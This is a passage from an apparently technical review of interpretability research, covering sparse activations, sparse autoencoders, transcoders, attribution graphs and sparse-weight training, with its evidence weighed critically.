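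Rescaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. This is direct evidence that one neuron can control a step of the computation. It is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for being easy to describe and left the other 234 out of the groups.

### A neuron can matter without having one meaning

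These results show that few neurons matter on a given task, but not that each neuron has a single meaning. Llama's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones, because each multiplies two readings of the stream, so Arora and colleagues used separate automatic labels for the two signs. The two labels were sometimes unrelated. One neuron in their agreement circuit had a positive label about words such as "There" and "Here" and a negative label about the letter G in the context of train stations. Another had one label about verbs of action and one about counts of sisters.

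Their addition experiment shows the same thing, starting from a task the model performs. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that affected its answer only when the sum ended in a particular digit. The best neuron for the digit 1 scored higher on a random sum ending in 1 than on a random other sum 99.9% of the time. But its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, which did almost as well at picking out sums ending in 7, had a description about years in discussions of US presidents. In each case, knowing the neuron's role in these sums wouldn't tell us what it does elsewhere, and reading its description wouldn't lead anyone to look for arithmetic.

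Some of the mismatch may come from poor descriptions rather than from the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports more favorable results for the strongest neuron activations, which explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as those of a transcoder, a dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Many transcoder latents were close copies of single neurons. The rest varied between training runs, but many represented interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own.

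### Training language models to use few neurons

If ordinary training leaves neurons with several meanings, a stricter limit on how many can fire at once might separate those meanings. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer* with 35 small models trained on short children's stories, each with five layers and a stream width of 256. They varied the number of MLP neurons and how many could be active on each token, enforcing the limit with ReLU followed by top-k. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight can fire on each token.

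They scored neurons with a version of the detection test described earlier, using 20 passages for each neuron. Half of these activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. The results are averages over 100 neurons:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
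| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Adding neurons alone helped a little, but most of the gain came from the top-k limit. This is probably the cleanest evidence that sparse activation makes neurons more readable, because the comparison keeps the width fixed. The test still samples strong activations more often than weak ones. Unlike SoLU, though, top-k sets everything below the cutoff to exactly zero, which leaves no small activations for a later step to enlarge.

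The price was more neurons. The sparse model needed eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss. Across all 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss to a simple formula, where M is the number of neurons divided by the stream width and K is the number allowed to fire:

loss ≈ 1.70 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and having 2.3 times as many neurons makes up for it. That seems acceptable, but the fit covers only these tiny models, and nobody knows whether the exponents hold for larger ones.

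Circuits were also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting every MLP neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero preserved 95% of that probability, while setting only those 11 to zero reduced it to a fifth of its original value. One of the neurons represented hunger, and pushing it strongly negative made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. On 15 other prompts, 14 circuits reached 95% of the full model's probability within 50 neurons, and the median circuit needed 12. These counts exclude the attention layers, which ran in full.

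Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse, training a dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse ones, which dealt with body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". So at least here, the polysemantic neurons resulted from compressing a readable layer into fewer units. However, the features in such a small model are mostly simple, such as loud noises, planning verbs and the moral at the end of a story. We can't tell from this experiment whether neurons for more abstract ideas would separate as well.

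Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, used larger models and more varied text, and applied top-k instead to the vector that each layer passes on. They kept 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries in every layer except the last two. This gives the residual stream the special axes it normally lacks, so they could follow a single entry through the layers and through training. One entry became selective for the word "work" first in the lower layers and later in nearly all of them.

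They measured readability by how widely an entry's activity is spread over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution was 6 to 7 in the sparse models, compared with about 9.4 in the first layers of the dense ones. If these figures use natural logarithms, an entry in a sparse model is still spread as widely as one that responds equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens. Entropy can also be low when those tokens are unrelated, because setting most activations to zero narrows the distribution regardless of which activations remain.

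A second measure is how uniform the similarities in meaning are between the tokens that activate an entry most. The sparse models scored lower on this too, but tokens that were all equally unrelated would also get a low score. The intervention examples are more convincing, though the researchers picked them by hand. Increasing one entry filled a story with so many number words that it stopped making sense.

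The largest sparse model that Takahashi and colleagues trained lost a lot of accuracy on some benchmarks, though they describe its accuracies as competitive. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing gets about 25%, accuracy fell from 64% to 33%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it fell from 37% to 28%, again close to guessing. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 9.3 to 11.6, which is worse than the 11.2 reached by a dense model of the same width with only 8 layers instead of 24. The more readable model is therefore much less capable, and some of the complexity may be missing because the model no longer does the things that required it.

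### When too few units are active

Pushing activation sparsity further can leave many units unused. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) train an image model together with an attached dictionary of 8,192 latent units, gradually cutting the number of active units from 500 to 50. They use two sets of small synthetic images. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in five ways, such as size and position, and Shapes3D contains color images that vary in six.

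The researchers counted a unit as dead if it was active on fewer than one image in a thousand, and as specialized if its activity was closely related to one of the ways the images varied. The share of dead units rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D. With an L1 penalty instead of top-k, the shares were even higher, at 41.7% and 90.6%. Training for another 100 epochs (passes through the data) revived none of the dead units on dSprites and only about 3% on Shapes3D. Reconstruction error stayed stable, so monitoring it would not have revealed the change.

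On Shapes3D, the number of specialized units fell from 905 to 328 with top-k. (For dSprites, the paper gives two conflicting counts.) Roy and colleagues call this a collapse of interpretability, but a milder reading is also possible, that the dictionary lost units without the remaining ones becoming noticeably less specialized. About 12% of the living units were specialized at the start and about 11% at the end. With the L1 penalty, only 86 specialized units remained, but they were also about 11% of the survivors. Images that vary in only five or six ways may also not need thousands of units. Two small image datasets are far too little evidence for the title's claim of a fundamental limit.

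Many neurons also died in Korznikov and colleagues' language models, but only in the most extreme setting. With 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 22.9% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model, even though inactive neurons were restarted every 1,000 training steps. Korznikov and colleagues counted a neuron as dead only if it fired on fewer than one token in a million. That threshold matters a great deal, because the average neuron in their main model fires on about one token in a thousand, which would put it on the edge of counting as dead by Roy and colleagues' standard. A neuron that fires this rarely might be useless, or it might precisely detect something rare.

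## What do learned dictionaries reveal, and what do they leave out?

A learned dictionary doesn't change the network, so it avoids the performance loss that comes with training a model to use few neurons, and it works on any model whose activations researchers can record. But researchers have to show that the dictionary's description matches what the model does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

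An SAE takes an activation vector x, often from the residual stream, and rebuilds it in three steps. The encoder computes one number per latent by multiplying x by a matrix and adding a bias. A sparsifying function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining number by that latent's own direction and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

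Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus, in the standard version, an L1 penalty on the latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should learn. They hope that allowing only a few latents to be active at once will lead each one to represent something that recurs in the data.

The triangle from the first section shows how this can go right or wrong. Features A, B and C lie along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE uses these three directions for both its encoder and its latents, and keeps only the largest latent. When A is present alone, the A latent has strength 1 and the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are both present, x is (0.5, 0.87), their latents tie at 0.5, and keeping only one gives a poor reconstruction. If the SAE adds a fourth latent along (0.5, 0.87), that latent has strength 1 and reconstructs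 the pair exactly. The error is now zero in both cases with one active latent, but the dictionary contains an entry for "A and B", which is not one of the network's features, and the A latent is inactive when A appears with B.

Much of the work on SAEs has gone into the sparsifying function. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set out the main variants:

| Variant | Which latents stay active |
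|---|---|
| ReLU | All with a positive input, while the L1 penalty keeps the number low |
| Gated | Those a separate gate selects, so that the penalty doesn't shrink their strengths |
| TopK | The k largest on each input |
| BatchTopK | The N × k largest across a batch of N inputs, so some inputs get more than others |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent |
| Matryoshka | As in BatchTopK, but within nested dictionaries of increasing size |

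Their own variant chooses k, the number of active latents, from a prediction of how complex the text is. On sample texts in one small model, k ranged from 103 for the simplest to 394 for the most complex. The number therefore depends partly on the text and partly on a setting the researchers chose, and is not a fixed property of the model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that early dictionaries for small transformers contained latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024 researchers had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, with dictionaries of millions of latents. This was the first sign that readable units could be found in models of that size, but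 the evidence mostly showed that people could read the latents, not that the model computed with them.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turns one vector into the next. Thousands of neurons lie between a latent before the MLP and a latent after it, and the effect of the first latent on the second depends on which neurons are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. If an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, we still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

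A transcoder avoids the neurons. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of latent i to the input of a later latent j at the same token is a product of two factors:

contribution = (activation of i) × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

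If the dot product is 0.6 and latent i has an activation of 3, latent i adds 1.8 to the input of latent j. If latent i is inactive, it adds nothing. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent, keep the earlier latents that contribute most to it, repeat this for each of those, and merge the resulting paths. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses SAEs and transcoders together to find circuits in GPT-2 Small.

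A latent's weights can indicate what it detects, even without example text. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably detects Eastern European surnames.

The researchers also compared 50 random transcoder latents with 50 random SAE latents from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the interpretable SAE latents were simple, with 16 of the 38 seeming to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the 41 from the transcoder. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing an MLP with its transcoder also preserved the model's loss at least as well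 as using an SAE with similar sparsity. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the idea to a whole model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

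ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here a^{ℓ′} holds the activations of the latents that read from layer ℓ′. Training minimizes the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty uses tanh, which levels off at 1, so it stops pushing down latents that are already strongly active.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter circuits because each latent can write to several layers, and successive layers often repeat the same work. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer version had all its Copenhagen latents in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but its structure differs from the model's. If the repeated steps matter in the model, for instance because Copenhagen and Denmark representations keep reinforcing each other, the graph doesn't show it.

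To explain one output, such as "Austin" after "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the researchers build an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors by which its normalization steps divide the stream.
2. They replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and add an error node, a constant equal to whatever the reconstruction missed. The result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
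3. They hold the attention patterns, normalization factors and errors fixed. The only nonlinear step left is each latent's activation threshold, so the input to every latent is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error nodes.
4. They draw an edge for each contribution. Its size is the source's activation times the total weight of all the linear paths from the source to the target, including those through attention heads.
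5. They prune the graph. To measure a node's influence, they scale the absolute values of the edges into each node to sum to 1, multiply along each path to the output, and add up the paths. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output, this path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.3.
6. They label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

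A graph can have millions of edges before pruning, even for a short prompt. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by about 20%. On one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the share of important inputs it accounted for from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced the share to 0.58. Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The small diagrams in papers are researchers' summaries of these graphs.

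### What the graphs have explained

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. In the Dallas graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates in parallel.

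The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" latents made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't respond to a change of state. However, they suppressed latents by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is a stronger change than removing them.

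Lindsey and colleagues also studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the likely final word, but doing the same at other tokens had no effect. They found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

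For 36 + 59, the graph in *Circuit Tracing* has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 made Claude answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The paths are probably real, but this account of how they combine is incomplete.

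These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues also report broader measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Next token unchanged when the transcoder replaces every MLP (18-layer model) | 50% of prompts |
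| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model, 10 million latents, 88 active per token | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million latents, 235 active per token | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |

The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test, which used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence and let errors build up across all the layers. But the figure applies to a small model, and Barez and colleagues point out that nobody has done enough testing on unfamiliar inputs. The exact match in step 2 isn't evidence of accuracy, because the error nodes guarantee it.

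A harder test is whether the graph's model and the original respond to a change in the same way. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions) and a squared error of about 40%. The discrepancies grew over later layers, so the graphs predict nearby effects reasonably well and distant ones much less well.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced tools for building these graphs on open-weights models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts a report on replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

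### What the graphs leave out by design

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out a large part of the computation. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why that information moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". A language model can complete the name with an attention head that attends to the word after the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Claude shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the answer, which is already obvious from the text.

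The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that fires on the tokens after option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Through a separate investigation, the researchers found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and experiments confirmed that these latents matter. They describe the graphs as essentially useless in many cases where attention does the important computation, and suggest learning dictionaries for attention layers as well.

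Their experiments on the transcoder latents also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal how a change would have redirected attention.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive latents. In Claude, latents for known people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" latents. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, we need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, which the graph doesn't show. The researchers worked around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". This works when someone already suspects which missing latents matter, but otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive latents to search.

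### Where the complexity reappears

Error nodes are the most visible part of what learned dictionaries leave out. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. Even small errors matter over long paths. If every latent gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, 64% of the influence remains after tracing back two steps, and 41% after four. This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders do better than ordinary ones. On one example prompt, both types accounted for about 80% of the important inputs to individual nodes, but 61% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt with the cross-layer version, compared with 37% with the ordinary one.

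Learned dictionaries can miss much more on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. This is a serious problem for using the method to check a model's safety, because attacks are often written to look unlike ordinary text.

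A larger dictionary reduces the error but makes the latents more specific. Barez and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In splitting, a general latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This can help, for example if a latent for "bank" splits into one for finance and one for rivers. In absorption, a narrow latent replaces a general one on some inputs. A latent for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a separate latent for "short" is active and already includes the S direction. The general latent then looks like a detector for words that start with S but has exceptions that are missing from its description. The "A and B" latent in the triangle arises from the same pressure toward sparsity, since it allows one latent to be active instead of two.

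Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore group latents by hand, which makes the diagrams readable but means the explanation depends partly on the judgment of the person who groups them. Grouping also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different members of a group may be active on each.

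The latents also depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than 50% of their latents. Common and clear latents tend to recur, while rare ones vary. The triangle shows how this can happen without either dictionary being wrong about the vectors. The vector (0.5, 0.87) can be written exactly as the sum of the A and B directions or as a single "A and B" latent. Good reconstruction doesn't establish which description the model uses. The survey therefore recommends treating a dictionary as one valid approximation rather than as a list of the model's true features.

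Researchers would like to read the weights between latents once and learn how the model behaves on every prompt, but some of these connections arise only by chance. The latents all write to and read from the same stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in absolute value, but among 10 million random directions, dozens will have one above 0.1 with any given direction. Even a large weight has no effect if the two latents are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

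They tried to filter out this interference by weighting each connection by how the latents behave on real text:

adjusted weight from i to j = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

V_ij is the raw weight, a_i and a_j are the latents' activations, and E is the average over many tokens. If two latents are never active together, E[a_i a_j] is zero and the connection disappears. This weighting made many more of the game latent's connections interpretable, but it also removes real inhibition. If latent i always prevents latent j from firing, the formula gives zero however strong the inhibition is. The formula can also make a tiny weight look important if two latents are often active together.

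Connections were much clearer when the researchers looked only at latents active on two-digit addition. For example, "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" latents both promote latents for sums ending in 5. Even in this simple setting, the researchers had mislabeled some latents when they relied on text examples. They thought a "6 + 9" latent represented any sum ending in 5, and discovered the mistake because they could test every possible sum. Outside arithmetic, researchers usually can't check every case.

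### Dictionaries for random networks

If a dictionary reveals what a model has learned, its results should be worse when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, in some copies and randomized them in others. They evaluated the SAEs with the fuzzing test described earlier, in which a language model uses a latent's explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activate that latent.

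In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had no consistent representation, and scores fell to near chance. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower than trained ones, so the overlap did not occur at every model size.

A likely explanation is that random layers still preserve information about which token they received. Latents can then detect particular words, and a latent that fires only on "serendipitous" is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The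 usual score misses this difference because a latent that detects one word can score as well as one that represents an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the dictionary instead. They tried three versions: a decoder frozen at random directions, an encoder frozen at random weights, and a "soft-frozen" decoder whose directions could move only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The rest of each SAE trained normally. The baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on all four measures:

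| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying, because researchers often treat successful interventions as stronger evidence than readable labels. But the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting point. Even with a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn which texts should activate each latent. The experiment therefore shows that these scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but not that the trained dictionary learned nothing.

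The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

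TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, at least when all were equally common. It also shows that recovery depends heavily on the sparsifying function. The failure on rare features may be the more important result for real models, since a dangerous or unusual behavior may well depend on something that rarely appears in the training text.

### Useful for detecting known concepts?

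Another test of a dictionary is whether it helps with a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* did this with probes on 113 datasets, mainly using the language model Gemma 2 9B. The researchers added probes built from 16 or 128 SAE latents to a set of ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

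One apparent success of SAE probes depended partly on a weak baseline. Probes that used only the last token of each text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets, and taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the ordinary methods a good way to combine tokens.

One failure looks like splitting. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" almost perfectly separated English sentences that contained the phrase from those that didn't, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A language model had written the description, which fit the English phrase but was much too broad.

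Dictionaries did better in one case where some labels were wrong. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, this single latent was more accurate than logistic regression or a probe with 128 latents, perhaps because the SAE had learned it without using the labels.

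*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts, and that most of the negative results come from testing them on the wrong tasks. Probing and steering start from a concept someone has already named, so a method trained directly on examples of that concept has an advantage. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as when auditing a model for unexpected biases or searching health data for new predictors.

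This distinction is reasonable, but baselines are still needed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a latent led the researchers to a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, in which the AI texts were more likely to end in a period. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens and looking at what activated it most. The dictionary had an advantage partly because its latents were already labeled on a public website. A dictionary can also list several separate reasons why two sets of text differ, while a classifier finds one overall direction.

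The attribution graphs are discoveries of this kind, and the tests of them on Claude's output are more convincing than an interpretability score. But partly random dictionaries did equally well on causal editing, so a graph built from one would be a valuable control, as would a graph built from ordinary neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons for subject-verb agreement matched circuits of SAE latents in size. In Ameisen and colleagues' broader comparison, however, neurons did worse than both kinds of transcoder, even with weak activations removed.

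### Making the connections sparse too

The training methods above reward sparse latents but not sparse connections between them. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a computer program, where a function with five arguments is much easier to understand than one with 32,000, however clear the arguments' names are.

Their method trains two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. They then consider the function that takes the input latents, decodes them, runs the MLP, and encodes the result as output latents. The Jacobian J of this function is a table of slopes. Its entry J_ij gives the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes. Adding the absolute slopes to the loss pushes most of them toward zero:

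loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|

Computing the whole table would be impractical because, with 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it would have about a trillion entries. But TopK leaves only k latents active on each side, so only k² slopes matter per token, or 1,024 when k is 32. The researchers also derived a formula for these slopes that needs just three matrix multiplications. On a small model, training a pair with sparse connections took 72 minutes, slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs separately at 33 minutes each.

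On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes. With a moderate penalty, the SAEs preserved the model's performance almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and their latents scored similarly on interpretability. A stronger penalty made reconstruction worse, mostly in the output SAE.

Unlike the fuzzing scores, this measure distinguished trained networks from random ones. The slopes were much sparser in trained networks, and adding the penalty made a bigger difference in them. Heap and colleagues had shown that a random network can easily produce interpretable latents, so this result is better evidence that the method finds something the model learned.

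A slope describes only the effect of a small change, so a latent with a slope of zero might still matter if it changed a lot. To check this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input latents whose median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of the pairs they tested, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly. Many of the remaining pairs had a threshold below which the output latent did not respond.

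This test changed one latent at a time on a particular token, so it doesn't show that a connection keeps the same strength on other tokens, as connections between transcoder latents do. The slopes are also near zero rather than exactly zero, so the number of connections depends on the cutoff. Pairs of strongly connected latents were generally interpretable, but the researchers found it hard to say exactly what each connection computed. So far the method covers one MLP layer at a time, in an older design that most recent language models have replaced.

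## Does training with few nonzero weights give smaller and truer circuits?

With Jacobian SAEs, researchers look for sparse connections in a description of the model, while the model itself stays dense. A more direct approach is to force most of the model's weights to zero.

### Pruning a trained network

Engineers have long pruned trained networks, removing weights to save memory and computing time. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning also makes a network easier to understand. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, in rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights, resetting the others to their values from early in training, and retraining the network.

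To find interpretable units, they used images labeled pixel by pixel for colors, objects, scenes and other concepts. They called a unit interpretable if the overlap between the area where it fired and the area of one concept was more than 5% of the two areas combined. They tested 2,048 units in the last group of layers.

The number of interpretable units hardly changed until only about 17% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognized the same concept. Most of the weights were therefore unnecessary, but removing them didn't increase the number of interpretable units. The study didn't measure circuits, though, and the pruned networks had no extra units to spread their features over.

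Anyone who prunes a trained model also has to work out which connections matter. An interpretability note in the online Transformer Circuits Thread examines virtual weights, which connect parts of a transformer through the residual stream. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01. However, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so looking only at the largest ones would miss important parts of a circuit.

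### Keeping the largest weights during training

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, impose sparsity during training so that the model can adapt to having few connections. After each training step, they apply top-k selection to each weight matrix, keeping the entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if its next update is large enough to place it among those kept.

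The models start out dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero by the end. Most of the models have eight layers. They learn from Python code generated by early versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to understand because each entry concerns one pair of tokens, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

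The researchers combine sparse weights with the mild limit on activations described earlier, but sparse weights also affect activations on their own. As the weights became sparser, activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few large values, although the other values were rarely exactly zero. Sparse weights also allowed more activations to be nonzero before features became polysemantic. A model with sparse weights therefore seems to need less activation sparsity than a dense model.

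### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues applied the pruning search described earlier to their 20 Python tasks. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, whatever task loss the researchers required. Ablating only a task's circuit in the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

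Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which explains part of the difference between sparse and dense models. If ten neurons each read from the same ten channels, they have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only 15 in a sparse one. Fewer edges leave less to trace, but the task may still involve just as many units.

In a 2026 replication, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained similar models on short, simple stories and counted nodes instead of edges. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. So the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies between tasks.

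When Gao and colleagues widened a model without adding nonzero weights, its loss improved and its circuits shrank. The wider model had more neurons, each with fewer connections. When they kept the total size fixed and set more weights to zero, circuits shrank but the loss got worse. Training on more text improved the loss but generally made circuits larger.

### A circuit that closes strings

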